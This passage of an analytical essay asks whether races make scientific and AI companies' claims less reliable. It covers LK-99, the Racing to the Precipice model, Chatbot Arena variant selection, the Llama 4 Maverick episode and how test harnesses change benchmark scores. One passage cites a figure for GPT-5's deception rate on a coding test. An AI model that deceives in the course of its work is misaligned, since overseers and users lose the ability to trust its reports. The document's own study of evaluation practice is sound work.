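The prestige of a room-temperature superconductor may help explain why anyone would be tempted to misreport measurements, but that prestige would exist without a rival. A race can also make journals more eager to publish a sensational claim, but there is little sign of that in 2023, when *Nature* ran a sceptical commentary beside the paper. Its physical sciences editor told the South China Morning Post that reviewers had raised a number of questions, which revisions had largely resolved. Reviewers ordinarily judge the data they are given and cannot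 easily discover that the measurements did not happen as described.

### LK-99

On 22 July 2023 a group of South Korean researchers posted a preprint, a paper that no journal has reviewed, claiming that a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen was superconducting at ordinary pressure and well above room temperature. They called the compound LK-99. The preprint had three authors. A second preprint, posted less than three hours later, had six, only two of whom were on the first.

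A group member left off the first preprint said that it had gone online without the others' permission and contained many defects. Observers also pointed out that no more than three people can share a Nobel Prize in physics, though it is unclear whether this was a motive. Members of the group seem to have been racing each other, which plausibly explains the timing and poor state of the papers. It explains the error less well, because the group had worked on the material for years and apparently believed in it.

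LK-99 was cheap to make from common ingredients, and the preprints included a recipe. Laboratories around the world began making it within days, and some people shared their progress on social media. Most laboratories found no superconductivity. A few samples partly lifted off a magnet, like the one in the original team's video, but ordinary magnetism could explain this.

The drop in resistance had a simple cause too. The recipe also produces copper sulfide, whose crystal structure changes at about 104 °C and whose resistance falls steeply as it cools through that temperature. The Korean team had reported a sharp drop at almost exactly the same temperature. Researchers in Beijing measured copper sulfide and found a similar drop. In mid-August, about three and a half weeks after the claim was announced, a group at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart made pure crystals of LK-99 without the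 sulfide and found that they were insulators.

### Why some corrections took years

| Claim | Time to confirmation, refutation or retraction | What checkers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium compound, 1987 | 9 days | Common powders, a furnace and the names of the elements |
| Heat capacity result, 1988 | About 2 months | A superconductor with a more reliable composition |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | 39 days | Palladium, heavy water and careful heat measurements |
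| Schön's carbon-60, 2000 | 22 months | Devices that only he said he could make |
| Dias's first claim, 2020 | 23 months | Extreme pressure and data he was slow to release |
| Dias's second claim, 2023 | 8 months | Moderate pressure and the right sample |
| LK-99, 2023 | About 3½ weeks | Common ingredients and a published recipe |

How quickly a claim was confirmed or refuted depended more on how easily other people could repeat the work than on whether the claim was false. The yttrium compound is so easy to make that Grant and his daughter wrote a recipe for it using a pottery kiln. In January 1988, a Japanese newspaper briefly reported superconductivity in a bismuth compound without giving proportions or a method, and Chu's group reproduced it in three days.

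Even an easy experiment is hard to check if nobody knows exactly what to repeat. Dias's second claim needed far less pressure than his first, and failed replications appeared quickly, but he could answer that the other laboratories had made a different material. Honest mistakes can be hard to rule out for the same reason. Physics Today's *There's Still Some Resistance to Reports of Extra-High Tc Superconductors* (1994) reported that many experimenters since 1986 had seen fleeting signs of superconductivity above 200 K that would not reappear in new samples. A failed replication cannot show whether such a signal was an artefact or came from a trace of some unidentified compound.

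Schön and Dias were caught mainly by people who examined their data rather than repeating their experiments. Outsiders without the right sample may have only the original measurements to check, so withholding them can delay correction more than a difficult experiment does.

These cases are famous, so the pattern probably looks neater than it would in a random sample. Room-temperature superconductivity attracts hundreds of capable people who would gain from confirming or refuting a rival's claim. Someone who fabricates a modest result about an obscure alloy may face no such scrutiny, even if the alloy is cheap to make.

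## Does the argument from science apply to AI companies?

The evidence from science supports a general argument about why races to be first make claims less reliable. Applied to AI, it has five premises:

1. The first party to announce a result gains much more than the second.
2. Quality takes time, so anyone who keeps checking risks losing the race.
3. The claimant decides when to stop checking and what to report.
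4. Errors come to light too late, or cost the claimant too little, to deter them.
5. AI companies are in this position.

The conclusion that more rivalry makes AI companies' claims less reliable follows only if all five premises are true. For example, if errors were discovered quickly and did a company serious harm, it would have good reason to check carefully even in a close race.

### What the first company gains

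An AI company may lose very little by coming second. Structural biologists who lost a race still got 44 percent of the citations, and a company that launches a week after its rival can still sell its model. Companies also often report different tests, and a company can't lose a race on a test that no rival reports. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements.

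However, most developers do report a few of the same tests, such as GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), and a company can gain attention by being first to reach a high score on one. Attention can matter more than who published first. Rubin and Schneider argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that scientists tend to credit whoever they hear about first. James Sakoda published a computer model of segregation one issue before Thomas Schelling published a special case of it in the same journal, but the model is now named after Schelling, partly because Schelling wrote a popular book. The first premise is plausible for famous firsts but doubtful for most other scores.

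### Whether checking delays a launch

A crystallographer has to grow a crystal before she can X-ray it, but an AI company can test early versions of a model while it is still training the final one. With enough computers, it can also run twenty benchmarks at once. If testing never delayed a launch, competition from a rival could not cause a company to cut testing short.

Some checks still have to happen in order. Results from an early version may not hold for the finished model, because later training can change how it behaves. After a surprising score, somebody has to read the model's answers, find and fix any bug in the scoring program, and run the test again. Extra computers speed up only the rerun. The second premise is therefore weakest for automatic benchmarks and strongest for tests that rely on people, such as red teaming.

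### Who decides what to report

Researchers can compete without grading their own work. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces how AI research came to resemble a sport, with shared rules, scores and rankings. In 1986 DARPA, the US military's research agency, resumed funding AI projects after a decade of distrust. This time a separate government body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, set the tests and measured the results.

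The Netflix Prize, launched in 2006, also had a referee. Netflix offered $1 million for a system that predicted customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own. It kept one set of ratings private so that contestants could not tailor their systems to the final test. More than 50,000 people took part, and none of them could choose which final score to publish. The winning score was genuine, but it was a poor measure of the system's practical value. Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, because it would have taken too much engineering.

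AI companies usually both compete with one another and evaluate their own models when they launch them. Baack and colleagues describe the benchmarks highlighted at launch as a curated selection that is unlikely to reflect all of a company's internal tests. The third premise is the easiest to accept, at least for scores that companies report themselves.

### Whether errors cost anything

Customers will leave a company whose programming model can't write working code, and investors may sell its shares. Outsiders can test a released model within days, much as laboratories quickly tested the supposed superconductor LK-99. Orr and Kang give an early example of such a test from handwriting recognition. Bledsoe and Browning reported that their method recognised 78.4 percent of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky, two Bell Labs researchers, reproduced the method and tried it on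 their own collection of characters, it recognised 19.6 percent. The first figure may have been correct, since the handwriting was different, but the method clearly worked far less well on other people's writing.

But errors drive customers away only if the customers notice them. Someone who is happy with a model may not care that one of its scores was three points too high. By the time outsiders have published a lower figure, attention has moved on from the launch. Science has a similar problem. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) describes how the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with only 11 percent. The papers that failed to replicate had been cited about as often as those that replicated.

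Safety claims are harder to check than capability claims. Outsiders can't rerun a confidential test of whether a model helps with weapons if they have neither the questions nor the version the company tested. Customers are also unlikely to come across a rare danger in ordinary use. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on red teaming, user logs and feedback, and did not use published benchmarks. Five people are too few to represent an industry, but if their experience is typical, outsiders cannot repeat most of the safety tests that influence companies' decisions. The fourth premise is therefore much more convincing for safety claims than for claims about what a released model can do.

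### Would a company without rivals do the same?

A company with no rivals would still advertise to attract customers, impress investors and reassure governments, so an exaggerated claim is not in itself evidence of a race.

The argument can still hold despite this objection, because its conclusion is only that rivalry makes claims less reliable than they would otherwise be. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) gives one reason to expect this by comparing entrants in a machine-learning contest with an analyst working alone. The entrants can win by adjusting their models to score well on one fixed set of data, even if the models would do badly on future problems. The analyst has no prize to win that way. But a company without rivals is only partly like the lone analyst, because it still has an audience for its scores.

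At least four causes could therefore produce the same faulty claim, and they predict different patterns:

| Cause | Where faults should be most common |
|---|---|
| Priority | Contested firsts, and launches close to a rival's |
| Marketing | Advertised claims, whether or not a rival is near |
| Conflict of interest | Tests that the company funds, designs or marks |
| Difficulty of measurement | Tests of hard-to-define abilities, including those that outsiders run |

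The benchmark FrontierMath shows how a conflict of interest can arise. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. None of this shows that the score was wrong. The conflict would also have existed if no other company had been working on mathematics. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that a company has more incentive to influence a benchmark's design when more depends on the score, whether that is a regulator's approval or a victory over a rival.

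Measuring AI is difficult even for people with no commercial interest in the results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which responses were harmful. Difficulty alone should make scores too low about as often as too high, so if companies' own scores are usually too high, there is probably another cause.

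To isolate the effect of rivalry, one could compare a company's launches within days of a rival's with its launches at quiet times. Marketing and conflicts of interest should be about the same in both. If rivalry makes claims less reliable, the launches close to a rival's should have more faults, such as missing documents, later corrections and scores that outsiders can't reproduce. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that companies often cut planned safety evaluations short after a competitor announces a breakthrough. Records of each company's planned and actual testing times could confirm this.

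Such a comparison could still mislead. Major models may both attract rival launches and be harder to test, just as important proteins may both attract rivals and be harder to crystallise. It also matters whether the company expected a rival, since a surprise launch can't shorten tests that have already finished. Finally, a commercial race would leave the same pattern as a priority race, so one would have to check whether the faults were concentrated in claims to be first.

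### The case for rivalry

Rivalry can also help people find the right answer. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to discover the structure of a molecule. They could use X-rays, the more promising method, or guess and build models. If every chemist chose X-rays because they looked more promising, they would do so even when only model-building could work, and the community would fail.

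Suppose there are 40 chemists. The X-ray method has a 50 percent chance of working and model-building a 30 percent chance, at most one of them can work, and 15 people are enough to get almost everything out of either method. If all 40 use X-rays, the community has a 50 percent chance of success. (The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is Kitcher's.)

Now suppose they all want a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With 40 people using X-rays, each has a 1.25 percent chance of the prize, so some of them can improve their chances by switching to the less crowded method. They stop switching when 25 are using X-rays and 15 are building models, because everyone then has a 2 percent chance. The community's chance of success has risen to almost 80 percent, even though nobody was trying to raise it.

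This can fail if a method needs many people before it has a real chance, since nobody gains by being the first to switch. Kitcher's remedy was to have laboratory directors who could move a whole group at once, which AI companies can do easily.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argued that rewarding only the first discoverer is especially efficient when a second discovery adds little. This rule draws more researchers to the most promising approaches than rewarding effort would, while leaving some on the others. Rubin and Schneider reply that because credit depends partly on who is well connected, the rule can also lead away from the best division of researchers among approaches.

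The more important difficulty for reliability is that Kitcher assumed any answer would be recognisably right or wrong. Romero similarly objects that Strevens's argument works only if the first discovery is real and replicable. Both arguments explain how rivalry could produce more discoveries, but not how people would recognise the false ones.

Rivals can help check each other's claims, because they gain by exposing mistakes. An AI company has the staff and computers to rerun a competitor's published tests. But it can't rerun confidential ones, and it may hesitate to start a dispute that draws attention to its own scores.

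A benchmark can stay useful under intense competition. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, reliably supported progress for nearly a decade despite massive competitive pressure.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about safety precautions. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

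A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning, but makes disaster more likely if it would have won anyway. Teams choose the safety level where these effects balance, s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ reflects how much they differ in capability. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It is also lower when teams differ little in capability, because they can then gain a lot by taking risks.

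If every team's capability is public, the leader knows its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could win by cutting its own precautions far enough, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. At that point, overtaking is no longer worth the extra danger to the second team. The leader therefore takes more risk when it knows a rival is close. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.2, its safety is only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

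With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both capabilities are public. Ignorance is always safest in this model. But making capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own if enmity and μ are both low. With both at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

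Later work complicates the advice to keep capabilities secret. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. An experiment also suggests that leaders are not the only ones who take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice.

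The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose what precautions to take but publish no claims about them. A real company could admit that it neglected precautions, or exaggerate its benchmark scores despite taking every precaution. The incentives also differ, because a disaster in the model leaves the winning team with nothing, whereas a company that publishes a wrong score may lose very little.

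## Publishing the best of many benchmark scores

*Racing to the Precipice* describes teams that get ahead by cutting precautions. An easier option for a company launching a model is to take many measurements and publish only the flattering ones. This selective reporting can mislead readers even if every published number is correct.

A developer makes many variants of a model and can launch the one with the highest score, run one variant several times and report the best run, or try thirty benchmarks and publish twelve. It also chooses which rival models to include in the comparison. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it said the model beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in a launch text quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Google already had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which placed slightly above Maverick in a ranking that Meta cited, according to heise online's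 *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta could reasonably answer that it was comparing Maverick with models of its own class.

Reporting only some benchmark scores misleads readers when they don't know how many others there were. Some selection is reasonable, because developers have to choose which variant to release and few readers want to read thirty charts.

### How far the best score exceeds the truth

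Every benchmark score depends partly on luck. A model that can solve 80 percent of all problems of a certain kind will solve slightly more or less than 80 percent of any particular 500. The typical size of this error, the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points.

Suppose a company tests N equally good variants whose scores have independent errors. The luckiest variant then gets the top score. On average, that score exceeds the variants' true score by the standard error multiplied by the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For two variants, this multiplier is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

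| Variants tested | Average excess in standard errors | Average excess on 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 3.6 points |

A company could therefore gain almost three points by testing ten variants, without having improved the model at all.

In practice, variants differ in quality, so the company is partly selecting a better model. If σ is the standard error of each score and τ is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, luck accounts on average for σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the top scorer's lead over the average variant. Half the lead is real when σ and τ are equal, and four fifths is real when τ is twice σ.

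The company can find out how much of the winning variant's improvement is real by testing it again on new problems, where luck from the first test won't carry over. The objection is a good reason to test many variants, but not to publish the score used to choose between them.

Variants of one model also tend to fail on the same problems, so they are often lucky or unlucky together, and picking the best gains less than it would if their errors were independent. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead over a rival must be to remain convincing after hidden selection. In their examples, 27 similar variants raised the required lead as much as 5 to 19 independent variants would, depending on how similar the 27 were.

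Yang and Chen then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on six benchmarks. In 394 cases, a model ranked just above one from a different developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to rule out chance, even if the developer had tested only one variant. Hidden selection matters only for the other three. By their simpler calculation, the top model's lead could still be too large to attribute to chance if its developer had tested 13 to 17 hidden variants. By a stricter calculation, that limit could be as low as eight. They had no evidence that the developer had tested any.

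### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calls each contest a battle.

Simply counting wins would favour models that met weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability

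πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their battles.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about 2 million battles that covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once under code names. A company could then withdraw the weaker variants, and the Arena would not publish their scores.

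The researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images, but none from any academic laboratory. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some attributions may be mistaken, because models can be wrong about who made them. The researchers also could not see the variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and the Arena can say how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

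The researchers used a simulation to estimate the possible gain, but their figures are hard to reconcile. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points with 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points with 20.

They also tried the practice themselves. Most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the site. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

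### Who gets the data

A company that tests on the Arena also receives prompts from real users, which it can use to improve its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent.

Private variants account for some of the difference. The Arena also showed certain companies' models more often. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34 percent of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3 percent for a model from Reka, a small start-up. The Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score is based only on prompts users wrote while it was active, so a model that is good at Russian gets no credit if users later ask more questions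 in Russian.

To see how much the data could help, the researchers trained the same small model three times, with none, 30 percent or 70 percent of the training examples coming from the Arena. They tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts on which another AI model judges the answers. As the share of Arena data increased, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. Training on Arena data made the model better at answering Arena prompts without improving its general knowledge.

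### The Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. LMArena said the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also objected that ArenaHard has no human voters and so cannot show what would happen on the Arena.

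One disagreement, over open models' share of the activity, is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena rejected a claim that the share was only 8.8 percent and put it at 40.9 percent. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9 percent covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7 percent for open-weight models gives 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's number.

The main dispute was over how much testing many variants helps. LMArena said the simulation's large gains came from the spread between variants, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived.

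The earlier arithmetic supports LMArena's estimate of how much luck contributes. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants would therefore score about 14 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 13. Selecting the best of 20 variants would gain 50 points only if their measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck would account for only about a twentieth of that gain, and the rest would reflect voters' real preference for the selected variant. A larger gain from selection is therefore likely to owe a smaller share to luck.

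LMArena and the researchers also drew different conclusions from the two identical copies. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality. With margins of about 20 points either way, identical models would typically differ by about 12 points, and these differed by 17. But the researchers were also arguing that the difference was due to chance, which alone had been enough to put four other models between the two copies.

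The Arena's first public response disappointed Willison, who thought it avoided the most interesting point, which was that companies could withdraw variants without publishing their scores.

LMArena changed some of its rules in May 2025 (LMArena, 2025). If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, its model's score was provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all votes used for the leaderboard. The provisional label was a sensible warning, but 2,000 new votes do not remove the bias if the old ones still count. If a model already had 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 would reduce an 11-point excess to about 7.

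Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, extends the label to every model that a company tested anonymously before release. Companies can still test several variants, with no fixed limit, and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score and to allow perhaps three variants at a time. Arena also has a commercial interest here, since it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, according to its *FAQ*.

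### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta announced its Llama 4 models in *The Llama 4 herd* on 5 April 2025. It advertised a second-place Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick and attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Testers soon noticed that the version on the Arena differed from the one people could download.

The Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that its answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. When the Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable version, tested separately, ranked 32nd a week after the launch.

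That second ranking probably made the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder noted that score differences were often marginal and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released model 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, so both rankings put it far below second place.

Meta's score of 1,417 was for an experimental version, not the model it was offering for download. Voters may well have preferred the experimental version, so the score could have been a fair measurement of it rather than a lucky result. More votes would have made the score more precise but no more relevant to people who used the released model.

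Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the mixed results people were getting came from unfinished software at the services running the models. Al-Dahle wrote that Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready" and that the services would need several days to adjust. Al-Dahle also denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Software problems could explain poor answers in the first few days, but not why Meta promoted a score from another version.

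The Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters. It then updated its policies so that "this confusion doesn't occur in the future" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its 2026 policy requires companies that release a model early on the Arena to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they plan to release publicly.

As he was leaving Meta, chief AI scientist Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

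Reporting scores from a different variant of a model on each benchmark can produce a set of scores that no single variant achieved. Suppose one variant scores 90 in conversation and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 70 and 85. A chart showing 90 and 85 contains two correct measurements, but anyone who downloads either variant will get a worse model than the chart suggests.

### Missing benchmarks and faulty charts

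A company can also make its model look better by leaving out benchmarks. Suppose two models are equally good overall and each is ahead on ten of twenty benchmarks. If each company publishes only the ten its model leads on, each can show its model ahead on every benchmark it reports. Baack and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks developers highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one developer's announcements, so readers often have no rival score to compare.

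A missing score is poor evidence of concealment, because outsiders cannot tell from the public record why it is missing. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, point out that a developer may not have run the test, may have run it without publishing the result, or may have omitted the score for strategic reasons.

Scores can also be missing for an innocent reason. None of the four leading models in their comparison had a published score on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, because strong models now score too close to the maximum for these tests to distinguish them. The omission can help a weaker competitor. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, with no leading model's scores to compare against. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it scored 11.2, while Anthropic's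 Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7.

Charts can also mislead because of simple mistakes. At OpenAI's livestreamed launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, a chart of programming scores had a taller bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, which scored 52.8 percent, than for an older OpenAI model that scored 69.1 percent. Another chart listed GPT-5's deception rate on a coding test as 50.0 percent, while the figure on OpenAI's website was 16.5 percent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first chart a "mega chart screwup" and said the version on the website was correct.

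The direction of errors helps to distinguish carelessness from intent. People who select results make mistakes that favour their own product, but a single flattering error could also be careless, because careless people make mistakes in both directions. Somebody trying to flatter GPT-5 would not have tripled its deception rate, and OpenAI had already published the right figures where anyone could compare them.

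The Maverick case is harder to classify. Meta used the word "experimental" in its launch text, so it partly disclosed the difference between the versions. But a hurried employee could not have prepared a special version for voters by accident. LeCun's remark also suggests that this was deliberate, though it is one person's account. *The Benchmark Trap* treats the episode as a warning sign but concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove.

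### Selection and the timing of rival launches

As of late 2026, it is clear that companies test many variants on the Arena and that its rules allow this. The number of variants behind a particular score is usually unknown, so Yang and Chen calculate how many a lead could withstand instead of estimating how many were tested.

There is less evidence on rivalry. Only one company can hold first place on the Arena, so competition for it resembles a priority race more than an ordinary product launch does. Singh and colleagues noticed that rivals often took first place within days of each other. A Google model reached the top on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model regained the lead a day later. In March 2025, models from OpenAI and xAI both reached the top on the same day.

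Singh and colleagues argue that Google must have been testing several variants at once, because a company could hardly develop a new model within a week. That seems likely. Google may also have kept a variant ready in case a rival overtook it, but the dates would look the same if both companies released updates often. The dates also don't show that scores were more inflated when a rival was close.

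The Arena's votes could provide a better test. If a company chose a variant that scored well by luck, its score should fall as new votes arrive after release. A larger fall for models launched close to a rival's would suggest that rivalry makes companies select more heavily among variants. This test would miss cases like Maverick, where the company chose a version that voters really preferred and released a different one.

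## Why the same model gets different scores, and whether published scores hold up

A company that tests only one variant of its model can still choose how to test it. A benchmark supplies the tasks, but whoever runs it decides the test setup: how to word the prompt, which tools the model can use, how many attempts it gets, how much computing power to use and how to mark the answers. Researchers call the software that runs the model during a test a harness or scaffold. Two honest testers with different setups can get very different scores from the same model.

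### What goes into a test setup

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is about as simple as a benchmark gets. But Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks independently, found that four popular programs for running it used four different prompts. Their default temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, the average score varied between 74 and 80 percent. Chance could explain that whole range because the benchmark has so few questions, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

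**Tools** matter far more in agent benchmarks, where a model works through a task in many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, Epoch reports that changing the harness made a difference of up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The **number of attempts** can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If the tester gives it five tries and counts any success, its chance rises to 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). That is a fair measure for a programmer who can run all five answers and keep the one that works, but not for someone who can't tell which answer is right. The tester can instead score the model's most common answer. If the model is right 60 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its most common answer in five tries is right 68 percent of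 the time. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, this method lowers its score to 32 percent.

The **computing budget** limits how long a model can reason. Faults at the companies that host open models make a model look worse than it is. Some hosts cut answers off too early. Others were too busy and returned errors, and Epoch, which tested these hosts, counted answers that never arrived as wrong. One host ignored the requested level of reasoning, so the model did equally well at all three levels.

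A program can score a multiple-choice answer by its letter, but longer answers often need a second AI model to grade them, and Epoch says the choice of grader can affect the score considerably. Scores also sometimes cover only part of a test. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70 percent, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 percent, depending on the other 23.

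### Memory and ARC-AGI-3

A 2026 dispute over the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gave the clearest example of how much the setup can affect a score. The benchmark, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts models into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling them the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs on each level compared with the median for people who completed that level.

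ARC Prize's standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with it, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to lost memory. The model reasons privately before each move, and the standard setup discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest messages.

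OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. (People do not score 100 percent on this scale either. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would get 48 percent.)

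ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize had reason to be wary of custom setups. In tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a known game with the help of a hand-built harness, but 0 percent on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The people who built the harness had done much of the thinking. This objection applies much less to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about the games.

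When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways on games that it keeps from the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
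| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the adapted setup than at the highest with the standard setup. The adapted setup was also cheaper to run at every reasoning level, presumably because Astra repeated less of its earlier work.

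Astra's standard score was twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. That may be chance, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Its policy caps spending at $10,000 a run, but every run in the table cost more than that, so few outsiders could afford to repeat them.

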